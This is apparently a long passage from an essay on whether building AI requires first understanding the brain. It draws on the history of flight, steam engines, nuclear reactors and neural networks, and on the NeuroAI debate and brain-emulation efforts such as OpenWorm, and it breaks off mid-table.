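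Inside it they put a balance that compared the lift of a model wing directly with the force on a flat plate in the same wind. k and V affect both forces equally and cancel out, so the brothers could measure the lift coefficient without knowing the right value of k or the exact speed of the air. They systematically measured nearly 50 shapes, at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2½.

Some of the Wright brothers' results contradicted all earlier findings. For example, the wind put more pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees to it than at 45. If that was true, a weather vane made of two plates set 80 degrees apart should not point straight into the wind. They built one, and it swung off to one side as predicted. NASA says they also found that Lilienthal's figures were correct for his own short, rounded wings but did not apply to their long, narrow ones.

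The Wright brothers used their own tables to design the 1902 glider, which made nearly 1,000 flights. They had hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but found that nobody could explain exactly how a ship's propeller worked, even after a century of use. So they spent months working out a theory themselves, treating a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral. On 17 December 1903, Orville flew for 12 seconds under power, and later that day Wilbur flew for 59 seconds. In a 1919 letter that the Shapell Manuscript Foundation reproduces, Orville said it was really the laboratory work that made the powered machine possible.

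The Wrights needed accurate knowledge of wings and got it by testing them, so their example does not show that inventors can succeed without understanding anything. A full explanation of why wings produce lift took roughly another fifteen years and came largely from physicists in Germany and Russia.

### Steam engines and nuclear reactors

Steam engines went much longer without a theory. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. In the 1760s, James Watt realised that cooling and reheating the same cylinder wasted most of the steam, so he added a separate chamber for condensing it. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine.

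Carnot argued that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. Later physicists expressed this limit as a maximum efficiency of 1 − T₂ ÷ T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ the temperature of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313 ÷ 373, or about 16 per cent. Newcomen's engines had reached about 1 per cent at best. Engineers could use the theory to work out how much room for improvement they had and to understand why hotter steam would help. Carnot developed it while wrongly believing that heat was an indestructible fluid.

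The steam engine's biological counterpart is the horse, whose work it took over. Watt measured his engines in horsepower so that customers could compare them with the animals they replaced. Physiologists did not work out until 1954 that a muscle contracts when the filaments inside it slide past each other. By then, engines had replaced most working horses.

Physicists, by contrast, understood nuclear fission before they built a reactor. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced a much lighter element, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting. Other physicists then measured how many neutrons each split released. Enrico Fermi's group used these results to design the first reactor, which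 ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

It is hard to see how anyone could have built a nuclear reactor by tinkering. If 1,000 nuclei split at the start and each split causes 0.9 others on average, only about 5 nuclei will split in the fiftieth round after that. If each split causes 1.1 others, about 117,000 will. Below the threshold of one, a pile of uranium and graphite produces no useful power, so an inventor without a theory would have had no working machine to improve.

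Wilbur had similarly pointed out that a boat doing 40 miles per hour with 1,000 horsepower would still do 4 with one, but an aeroplane with too little power does not fly at all. He thought this was why people had solved travel by land and water in the nineteenth century but not flight until the twentieth. So theory matters most where a poor version of a machine does not work at all. Language models have been more like boats, because early ones wrote clumsy but recognisable sentences and developers could improve them step by step.

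Even the reactor gives the brain-first argument only limited support. Its builders needed a theory of the uranium and graphite pile they were building, but they did not need to understand the Sun, the most obvious natural source of nuclear energy.

### Why a complicated brain is poor evidence

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, uses the history of flight to criticize a family of brain-first arguments. He argues that the human brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are "almost zero evidence" that it will be difficult to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

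Even if engineers could match human ability with a very simple network ten times the size of a brain, evolution would still have produced a complicated brain. In Kokotajlo's words, "my brain would still look the way it does." A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even more dangerous. A longer childhood for learning would give predators more time to eat the child, so built-in instincts are safer. Evolution also works on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it can accumulate intricate improvements without extra difficulty.

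Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose the brain is 99 per cent likely to be complicated if AI is hard to build, and 98 per cent likely if AI is easy to build. Someone who first thought both hypotheses equally probable, and then learned that the brain is complicated, should raise the probability that AI is hard from 50 per cent to 99 ÷ (99 + 98), which is 50.3 per cent.

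Kokotajlo criticises any argument of the form "the brain has property X, evolution took ages to produce X, and we don't know how to build it, so AI is far off." To repair it, a sceptic must show that AI needs X and that engineers won't find a way to supply X soon after they have the other ingredients. His example of X is people's ability to learn from little data. Aeroplanes use energy far less efficiently than birds, and a bird that inefficient would soon die, but aeroplanes are still useful. Machines might also be useful even if they need far more examples than a child does.

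Kokotajlo then makes the best case he can for the other side. For work such as running a company or leading an army, there may be too few examples for a machine that needs many to learn, and mistakes do serious harm. Researchers had tried for decades to make machines learn from less data, and larger networks were improving too slowly to close the gap with people. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't yet accept it, because he has not checked its claims and suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight was far off. Language models have since learned to do a great deal of skilled work without closing that gap, so closing it was not necessary for those tasks, but it may still be for tasks with few examples.

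The argument seems right, but it only removes a reason to think that AI is hard to build, without giving any reason to think it is easy. Kokotajlo does not claim otherwise.

### Engine power and computing power

He draws a positive reason from the history of engines. He thought the main obstacle to powered flight had been *power-to-weight ratio*, the power an engine produces for each kilogram it weighs. If so, people should have flown soon after engines matched the muscles of birds, which have to lift themselves. He began writing before he had any figures. His assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected data on historical engines, and the data showed their ratio rising over time and reaching that of bird muscle at about the time of the Wrights' flight.

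Kokotajlo compares the size of a neural network and the length of its training to engine power. The counterpart of bird muscle is a network as large as a human brain that trains for as long as a human lifetime. He does not claim that a machine of that size would automatically be intelligent. More power does not fix a bad design, but it makes a good one easier to find because engineers can tolerate inefficiency. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade of its invention.

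In 1901 Wilbur saw the problem differently. He said that inventors had already solved wings and engines to a certain extent, and that once they could balance and steer, "the age of flying machines will have arrived." He thought a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would probably be enough, and said several builders had already made engines that weighed about half as much per horsepower. In the 1890s a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground, then crashed because its operators could not control it.

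The failure of Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, supports the same conclusion. His engine weighed roughly 200 pounds and produced about 52 horsepower. The Wrights had planned to keep their engine within the same weight, and it produced 12 horsepower. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew.

These facts are still compatible with Kokotajlo's claim about the decade. Nobody could have flown far with a Newcomen engine, and once light engines existed, several people came close within a few years. But power did not solve the problem of control, which is easy to overlook. Kokotajlo himself overlooked it when he imagined that, with engines a hundred times stronger, a crude craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity would work. The Wrights reported that earlier experimenters had tried a low centre of gravity and that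 it made their machines swing like a pendulum. Kokotajlo has since admitted the mistake, though he stands by the general point.

### How far flight resembles intelligence

Flight, unlike intelligence, has an agreed test. In 1903 any bystander could check that the Wrights' machine had taken off under its own power with a man aboard, moved forward without losing speed and landed safely. Nobody disputed what flying was, even when the Smithsonian claimed, from 1914 until 1942, that Langley's machine had been the first *capable* of flight.

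Boing Boing (2010) reprints part of a parody that plays on this difference. Learned birds explain that gliding is far from "Strong A.F.", or artificial flight, which requires a machine to pass the "Tern Test" by convincing an average bird that it is a bird. The parody is a fair joke about people who judge machines by their likeness to us. However, it works because readers know what flight is without reference to birds, and they have no idea of intelligence that is similarly independent of humans. This objection to the comparison is much weaker when people name the tasks in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did in their bet. Even with flight, the result depends on which tasks are chosen, since an airliner can cross an ocean with 300 passengers but can't land on a twig or find its own fuel.

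A second difference is that people partly understood aerodynamics by 1903. The Wrights had an equation of the right form and could correct the wrong numbers in it. No comparable equation gives a machine's intelligence. Developers have rules that predict how a network's errors will fall as it gets larger and trains on more data, which they found by experiment, much as the Wrights found their lift coefficients. But these rules predict errors at a task such as guessing the next word, not which abilities will follow.

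Flight is also a problematic choice of example, because people remember the aeroplane for having worked. Fusion power suggests a different lesson. Physicists explained in the late 1930s how stars release energy by fusing atoms, but engineers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without yet building a commercial power station. Flight may also be easier to achieve than human intelligence. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while only one living species writes books, even though elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours. Kokotajlo himself calls the case of flight weak evidence and would like someone to study more attempts to build something that nature already had.

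Yudkowsky had warned against this style of reasoning in two 2008 essays. He was criticising AI enthusiasts who expected a neural network to think because it was "just like the human brain". In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he pointed out that earthworms have neurons too. Beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, but a computer adds because its designers understood addition. In *Failure by Analogy*, he wrote that an aeroplane would fly just as high if no bird had ever existed. On this view, the Wrights had good reason to expect success from their calculations, not from any resemblance between their aeroplane and a bird.

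He was right about the calculations of lift, which do not mention birds, although the method of control probably did come from them. His warning applies equally to sceptics who say that AI must need whatever the brain has and to optimists who say that AI will come because aeroplanes did. He also claimed that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how it would produce intelligence, and this claim has held up badly. When MinibearRex reran *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, another of his 2008 essays, for discussion in 2012, a reader replied that machine learning routinely produced programs that worked although nobody understood them. Language models have since confirmed this on a much larger scale.

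The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky's distinction between deep and superficial features. Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy* says that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, because its importance depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hammer's colour and texture are irrelevant to how hard it is to carry, but they matter a great deal if you want to hang it on a wall. If the question is whether builders must first understand nature's version, what matters is whether crude machines do anything at all and whether builders can measure small improvements. Language models meet both conditions, which makes them more like steam engines than reactors. This doesn't mean they will improve without limit. Steam engines had improved steadily for nearly two centuries by 1903, but they were still a poor choice for an aeroplane.

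## How much neural networks owe to brain science

The first neural network was a description of nerve cells, whereas the inventors of the aeroplane might have managed without birds. Neural networks are therefore the best evidence for the middle version of the brain-first argument, that engineers need certain principles from biology. The strength of that evidence depends on what engineers borrowed and whether brain scientists had to understand it first.

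### From the nerve cell to the perceptron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a simple switch that adds up the signals from other cells and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If each of two inputs contributes 1 when active, a cell with a threshold of 2 fires only when both are active (logical AND), and a cell with a threshold of 1 fires when at least one is active (OR). *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* (2023) traces the idea to Turing's work on the principles of computation, so it came partly from computing.

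McCulloch and Pitts gave no method for their networks to learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. In 1958 another psychologist, Frank Rosenblatt, described the *perceptron*, a network that adjusted its own connections after each mistake. His rule strengthened the connections from the active inputs if the network had failed to fire when it should have, and weakened them if it had fired when it should not have.

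Papert and Marvin Minsky showed in 1969 that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections can't learn some very simple tasks, such as firing when exactly one of two inputs is active. Suppose the connection strengths are a and b, and the threshold is t. The threshold must be above zero, or the cell would fire with no input. Each input has to reach the threshold alone, so a and b must each be at least t. But then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the cell also fires when both inputs are active. A network with a middle layer of cells can do the task, but Rosenblatt's rule gave no way to adjust the connections to that layer.

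### The cat's visual cortex

Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings of single cells in the visual cortex of cats, a part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Cells they called simple responded to a pattern, such as an edge, in one small part of the view, while complex cells responded to the same pattern anywhere in a somewhat larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima imitated this arrangement in the *neocognitron*, a program with alternating layers of simulated simple and complex cells. Yann LeCun and others trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989. Its successors, called *convolutional networks*, came to dominate computer vision.

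A convolutional network looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. If the image is 28 pixels square and the pattern 5 pixels square, the pattern fits in 24 × 24, or 576, positions. A detector for the pattern has 25 connection strengths, so a network that uses one detector for all the positions has to learn only 25 strengths, instead of the 14,400 it would need with a separate detector for each position.

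This sharing contradicts what Hubel and Wiesel found, as the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman points out in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). The simple cells in their 1959 paper were not copies of one another. They responded to areas of different shapes, ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across. Engineers took the layered arrangement from the cat, but they made the networks much easier to train by assuming that the cells were copies, which is false of cats.

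### Rewards and dopamine

*Reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, has a longer history of exchange with brain research. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to experiments on how animals learn. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light will also start to respond to a sound that comes before the light, even if food has never followed the sound. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted both to explain such results and to build machines that learn. In the 1980s they developed *temporal-difference learning*, in which a program corrects its predictions at every moment instead of waiting for the final reward:

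error = reward now + new prediction of future reward − previous prediction

Suppose a light always comes one second before a drop of juice, and the juice is worth 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the animal has learned that the light predicts juice, the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

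In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that cells releasing the chemical dopamine in monkeys' brains follow this pattern. They fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly, respond to the signal that predicts juice once the monkey has learned it, and go quiet if the expected juice doesn't come. The algorithm was already about a decade old, and it gave biologists an explanation of what the cells were doing.

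Gershman thinks that even the experiments on behaviour only weakly inspired the algorithm. Sutton and Barto based their 1981 and 1990 models of animal learning on largely the same experiments, but only the 1990 model used temporal differences, and they had worked out the engineering problem in between. Hassabis and colleagues include psychology in "neuroscience", which makes the algorithm's origins look more biological than they were. Sutton and Barto drew on how animals behave, and nobody had to know how the brain produces that behaviour.

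### Smaller borrowings

Several smaller ideas also came from thinking about brains. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading developer of neural networks, described the first two below in a panel discussion published by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). Hassabis and colleagues describe the others.

| Finding or theory about brains | Idea in AI |
|---|---|
| Nerve cells occasionally fail to fire when they should | *Dropout*: training switches off some units at random, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them |
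| A smooth S-shaped curve is a poor description of how a nerve cell responds | Units that stay at zero until their total input is positive, then respond in proportion to it |
| The hippocampus, a region that stores new memories quickly, replays them to the cortex | *Experience replay*: a program stores its past games and trains on them again |
| Animals attend to one part of a scene at a time | Networks that take a series of "glimpses" of an image |
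| Some connections become harder to change after learning | Training that protects the connections most important for earlier tasks |

These are real contributions, but none required an explanation of intelligence. For dropout, Hinton needed to know only that nerve cells are unreliable.

### Backpropagation

Training a network with several layers requires a way to adjust the connections in the middle. *Backpropagation* does this by calculating how much each connection contributed to the error.

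A simple artificial neuron multiplies its input by a connection strength, w. Suppose the input is 2 and w is 0.5, so the output is 1, but the right answer is 3. The error is half the square of the difference, which is ½ × (1 − 3)², or 2. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with w as (output − right answer) × input, or −2 × 2 = −4. The rate is negative, so raising w will reduce the error. Training raises w by a fraction of the rate's size. If that fraction is a tenth, w rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the error falls to 0.72.

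Suppose that the input of 2 came from an earlier neuron, which multiplied an input of 1 by its own connection strength, v, of 2. To adjust v, the program passes the difference of −2 back by multiplying it by the original w, 0.5, and then by the earlier neuron's input, 1. The result is −1, so v rises by 0.1, to 2.1. With both changes, the output is 0.9 × 2.1, or 1.89. In a large network, the program works backwards through the layers, repeating this calculation for every connection and over many examples.

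Hinton told the writer Martin Ford in an interview that it was "completely wrong" to call him the inventor of backpropagation, because many people had found versions of it, mostly independently. Psychologists helped develop backpropagation and show what it could do, but they got the method from calculus, and nobody had observed it in a brain.

Francis Crick, who had turned to brain research after helping to discover the structure of DNA, doubted that anyone would. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, called most such networks "unrealistic in important respects". A 2019 review, *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, gives the main difficulties, two of which appear in the example. To adjust v, the program needed the error at the far end of the network, whereas a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, seems to change only in response to nearby signals.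 The program also used the value of w to pass the error back. Synapses generally carry signals one way, so a brain would need a second connection of exactly the same strength in the opposite direction. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, adds that backpropagation separates learning from use, whereas brains probably don't.

The matching connections turned out to be unnecessary. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) passed errors back through random connection strengths, and the networks still learned. In the example, using 0.3 in place of w would give −0.6 instead of −1, which still raises v. A random number with the wrong sign would push v the wrong way at first, but during training the forward connections adjust until the feedback becomes useful. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in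 cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) cites evidence from many areas of the cortex that certain cells signal errors.

Brains may therefore learn by something like backpropagation, but the strong version of the brain-first argument gets no support either way. If brains do learn like this, engineers were using the method decades before biologists could confirm it. Otherwise, nearly all current AI is trained by a method the brain doesn't use.

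### The transformer and the supply of text

Large language models use a network design called the *transformer*, which Ashish Vaswani and others at Google introduced in 2017. As it processes each word, the network calculates a weight for each of the other words and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. When processing "it" in Levesque's sentence about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase, the network might give "trophy" a weight of 0.7 and "suitcase" 0.2.

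This mechanism is called attention, and researchers disagree about whether it owes anything to brain science. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, say it does because the cortex also gives more processing to relevant inputs, but the connection is loose. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, notes that scientists generally don't understand how attention works at the level of individual nerve cells, so engineers can't have copied it in detail. Vaswani and colleagues recommended the transformer because it translated more accurately and, by processing all the words of a sentence at once, trained faster.

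The other main ingredient was a vast amount of text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in neuroscience. He told the CBMM panel that the internet had done for AI what coal and oil did for the Industrial Revolution. Five years earlier, he said, researchers would have been discussing whether machines needed bodies or simulated worlds to learn abstract concepts, but it turned out that "there is this other way to do it".

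### Building without understanding

A language model can acquire abilities that its developers never programmed, such as addition. Being able to add helps the model guess what follows "17 + 25 =", so training it to guess the next word favours changes that make it add. Hassabis called AI an engineering science, in which people have to build a system before they can take it apart and understand it.

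Evolution also built brains without a theory of intelligence, by keeping the variants that left more offspring. Our own intelligence is therefore proof that a search can produce intelligence without anyone understanding it first, which engineers cannot do according to the strong version of the argument.

Training also searches far more efficiently than evolution. Mutations are random, and many animals have to live and die before selection separates the helpful ones from the harmful ones. In a network with a billion connections, testing each connection separately would take a billion trials to find which way to change them. Backpropagation calculates all billion directions at once, using about as much computation as running the network a few times.

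However, evolution ran for hundreds of millions of years across an entire world. A training run produces only what its examples and its measure of error favour, and those may leave out something that intelligence requires. The comparison shows that builders don't need a theory of how the mind works, but it doesn't show that any particular training method will be enough.

### The case for going back to the brain

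Hassabis and colleagues argued in 2017 that there are vastly many possible designs for an intelligent machine, probably very few of which work. The brain is the only proof that any does, so it is a sensible place to look for ideas. Engineers also have a reason to keep working on an algorithm that performs poorly if biologists find that it is central to how the brain works. But the paper called biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", so its argument is only the weak version of the brain-first argument.

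Research that uses findings about brains to design AI, and AI to explain brains, is now called *NeuroAI*. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) called neuroscience "an essential driver" of AI and proposed an embodied Turing test. An artificial beaver would pass if nobody could tell its dam building from a real beaver's. Like Humphrys, they expected the step from there to human intelligence to be much smaller, and the success of language models is evidence against their view too.

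*A critique of pure learning* (2019) answers the comparison with aeroplanes by pointing out that an aeroplane flies faster and further than any bird but can't dive into water to catch a fish. It argues that people who want "general" intelligence really want a close match to human abilities, which only a machine built much like a brain could provide. This is a good argument about a machine that has to match people at everything, but a much weaker one about a machine that has to do most of their work. Language models have already matched people at many tasks with a design that resembles the brain only loosely.

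In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers for a workshop on NeuroAI. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the workshop's original report, proposes that general intelligence requires a body, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. This is weak evidence, since the same reasoning would make a metabolism necessary too. The report also suggests that a body may be key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. Unless it specifies what an actually intelligent machine could do that a simulated one could not, no achievement by a machine without a body could count against this claim.

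### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, whose own algorithms drew on animal learning, made the best-known case against building human knowledge into machines. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method overtakes theirs by using much more computation. Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run."

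His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a US government speech recognition programme in the 1970s, competitors who used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to others who used statistical methods and far more calculation. In computer vision, researchers hand-designed programs to find edges and other features, then abandoned them for networks that learned features from data.

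Sutton slightly oversimplifies the pattern. Deep Blue's designers also put in a great deal of chess knowledge, and Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still have convolution and certain other regularities built in. In a reply, *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), who built Cog, argued that people still supply much of the ingenuity when they design such networks.

Sutton's lesson is also only a limited argument against neuroscience. He wanted researchers to stop building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space and objects, and to build in methods of discovery instead. A finding about how brains learn could still supply such a method. His examples do undermine the belief that someone must work out what a skilled person knows before a machine can have the skill.

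Gershman's objection is more general. He argues that nobody can derive principles from measurements of the brain without knowing what kind of structure to look for, and that researchers have often taken that knowledge from other fields, such as information theory and statistical physics. He recommends looking to the brain for convergence rather than inspiration. If engineers invent an algorithm and biologists then find evidence of it in the brain, the engineers are probably on the right track. The AI researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou takes a similar view in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022), saying that neuroscience can suggest what to attempt but engineers usually need mathematics to work out how.

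### Hinton's change of mind

In December 2022 Hinton was still looking for a more brain-like training method, according to TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022). He changed his mind a few months later. In October 2023 he told the CBMM panel that for 50 years he had thought making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but said, "I no longer really believe that."

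He had been thinking about how to make computing use less energy when he realised that digital networks might be better than brains. Many identical copies of a digital network can run at once, and it can store more knowledge in fewer connections. He suspected that such intelligence could never have evolved because it uses too much energy, so people had to create it.

Hinton also questioned the common claim that people learn from far less data than neural networks do. He said researchers had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network. The difference would be much smaller, he said, if they gave the same new task to an undergraduate and a trained language model.

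He still thought neuroscience had made a huge contribution, because without it few people would have believed that a large network of simple units could do anything complicated. Hassabis largely agreed. Six years after arguing that neuroscience was vital to AI, he said that its influence had perhaps peaked.

These are opinions, though they come from people with good reason to value brain science. They support a view somewhere between the weak and middle versions of the brain-first argument. Biology may have supplied an essential idea in 1943, but engineers already have that idea and don't need to wait for it.

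### Three gaps, and how they stand in 2026

A sceptic who holds the middle version has to name a principle that engineers still lack. Zador and colleagues come closest in their October 2026 paper based on the workshop. They identify three gaps in current AI that they think larger models alone are unlikely to close, and propose principles from neuroscience for each.

They write that AI "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table" and that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They recommend designing a robot's body and its controller together, just as animals' bodies and brains evolved together. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, and springy tendons store energy that a rigid robot's motors would have to supply. They also want robots to learn as infants do, by predicting the results of their own actions.

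This is the clearest of the three gaps, and household robots in late 2026 have not closed it. But the workshop paper also mentions machines that walk over natural terrain and others that race drones at champion level. Engineers achieved both with reinforcement learning, largely in simulation, without waiting for a new discovery about the brain. Better hands and more practice might also be enough for a robot to make the omelette.

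A doctor keeps learning from each patient, but most AI systems stop learning when training ends. Brains seem to keep learning by using two systems. The hippocampus stores an event after one or a few exposures, and the cortex then absorbs it slowly, partly during sleep, without overwriting what it already holds. Developers instead give AI systems notes and long inputs, which, Zador and colleagues write, "simulate memory without implementing learning".

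Such workarounds have achieved more than that phrase suggests, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. But Astra's connection strengths did not change as it played, so any lasting improvement would depend on what it had written down. The gap has narrowed for tasks that last hours, but it remains for jobs that people get better at over years.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models could often estimate quite well whether their own answers were right. The workshop paper's further claim that language models have no internal signal when they are making something up is therefore too strong. Models still invent facts, but not because they lack any such signal.

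Zador and colleagues put the electricity needed to train a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years (20 watts × 175,200 hours). Training the model takes about 14,000 times as much. Zador and colleagues propose chips that, like nerve cells, use energy mainly when sending a signal and store information where they process it.

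The gap in energy use between AI and the brain has grown. In 2023 Zador and colleagues put the energy used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at just over 1 gigawatt-hour. But models became far more capable as the gap grew, so inefficiency has made AI expensive without preventing it. A company also trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it can afford, while every person has to learn from the beginning. Gershman once suggested that Harvard's new institute for natural and artificial intelligence should limit its computers to the power of a light bulb if it really wanted AI inspired by biology, but the directors did not take his advice.

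So none of the three gaps is yet enough to establish the middle version of the argument. Brain research might well help with all of them, particularly memory, but engineers are also making progress by other means, and nobody has shown that those means must fail.

### Using AI to study the brain

AI now also strongly influences neuroscience. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and others compared networks trained to recognise objects with cells in the visual system of monkeys. They showed the same images to both, fitted a formula that predicted each cell's response from the activity of the network's units, and tested it on new images. For a late stage of the visual system, the best network accounted for about half of the variation in the cells' responses that was not noise. Nobody had designed its internal workings to match those cells, and networks that were better at recognising objects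 generally predicted the cells better.

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of people's brain activity as they read or heard sentences and stories. The best transformers predicted nearly all of the predictable variation in responses to sentences. Models that were better at guessing the next word tended to match the brain recordings more closely, which suggests that the brain's language system predicts upcoming words too.

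High scores of this kind can be misleading. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the data behind some of the language results. They found that splitting the recordings at random had put measurements taken close together in time into both the fitting and testing sets. On these splits, a formula that used only closeness in time scored higher than the language models. Gershman also notes that recent models of early vision do only slightly better than an untrained network.

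A harder test is to use a model to change brain activity. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas. When new volunteers read the sentences in a scanner, their responses went up and down as predicted. In 2025 researchers at Meta combined existing models of text, sound and video into a system that won a competition to predict people's brain activity as they watched films.

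These methods were still a small part of neuroscience in 2020. In *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) counted 855,691 neuroscience papers published between 1970 and 2020. About 3 per cent of them (26,374) had terms related to AI in their titles or abstracts.

Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) explain that such models excite many neuroscientists because a network learns its calculations from experience. Researchers can therefore ask which tasks and examples would lead a brain to work as it does, without first guessing every step. But a network that predicts what a brain does can be nearly as hard to understand as the brain itself. Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, warns that success in fitting networks to ever larger data sets must not distract researchers from finding out how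 the brain works.

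## Attempts to simulate a brain

If AI had to wait for brain science, its arrival date would depend on how fast brain science progressed. One demanding measure of that progress is the largest brain that scientists can reproduce in a computer. A *brain emulation* is a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds that it must do so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

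### The worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. The hermaphrodites have 302 neurons, while a person has about 86 billion. These neurons are enough for the worm to crawl, search for food, learn to avoid smells it associates with harm, and have periods of something like sleep.

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of nearly all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, the first *connectome*. The work took 15 years. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the task, so they traced the neurons through printed microscope images with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a chemical that affects the next, 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells, and 2,000 connections to muscles.

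Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts to simulate the worm's brain, a task that looked manageable because the brain is so small. Two teams published plans in the late 1990s but never carried them out. In 2004 researchers at Hiroshima University described a simulated worm that responded to a virtual poke on the head and did little else. They didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response.

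OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on 1 January 2010. A year later he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, were recruiting volunteers. *The OpenWorm Project* gives their goal as a simulated worm whose behaviour is statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real ones. Meanwhile, David Dalrymple at MIT planned to activate neurons in living worms with light thousands of times and record the effects. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He gave up in 2012, and Asterisk reported in 2025 that the problem was still open.

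OpenWorm's simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot yet find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. As described in 2018, the simulation sent signals from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm could not sense its own movements. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a February design document, counts the model of the nervous system as a success if the crawling it produces comes within 15 per cent of laboratory measurements. That is a sensible intermediate target, but it is far short of the original goal.

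A Chinese model called BAAIWorm went further in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and a body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the neurons sense next. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as real worms do. Its builders adjusted the strengths of most connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings, rather than measuring them.

Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without simulating the body. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, based on how quickly the predictions improved with more data, that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

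### Why a wiring map is not enough

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but the same connections can do different things. Suppose neuron C receives signals from A and B and fires when its total input reaches 1.

| Strength of A's connection | Strength of B's connection | C fires when |
|---|---|---|
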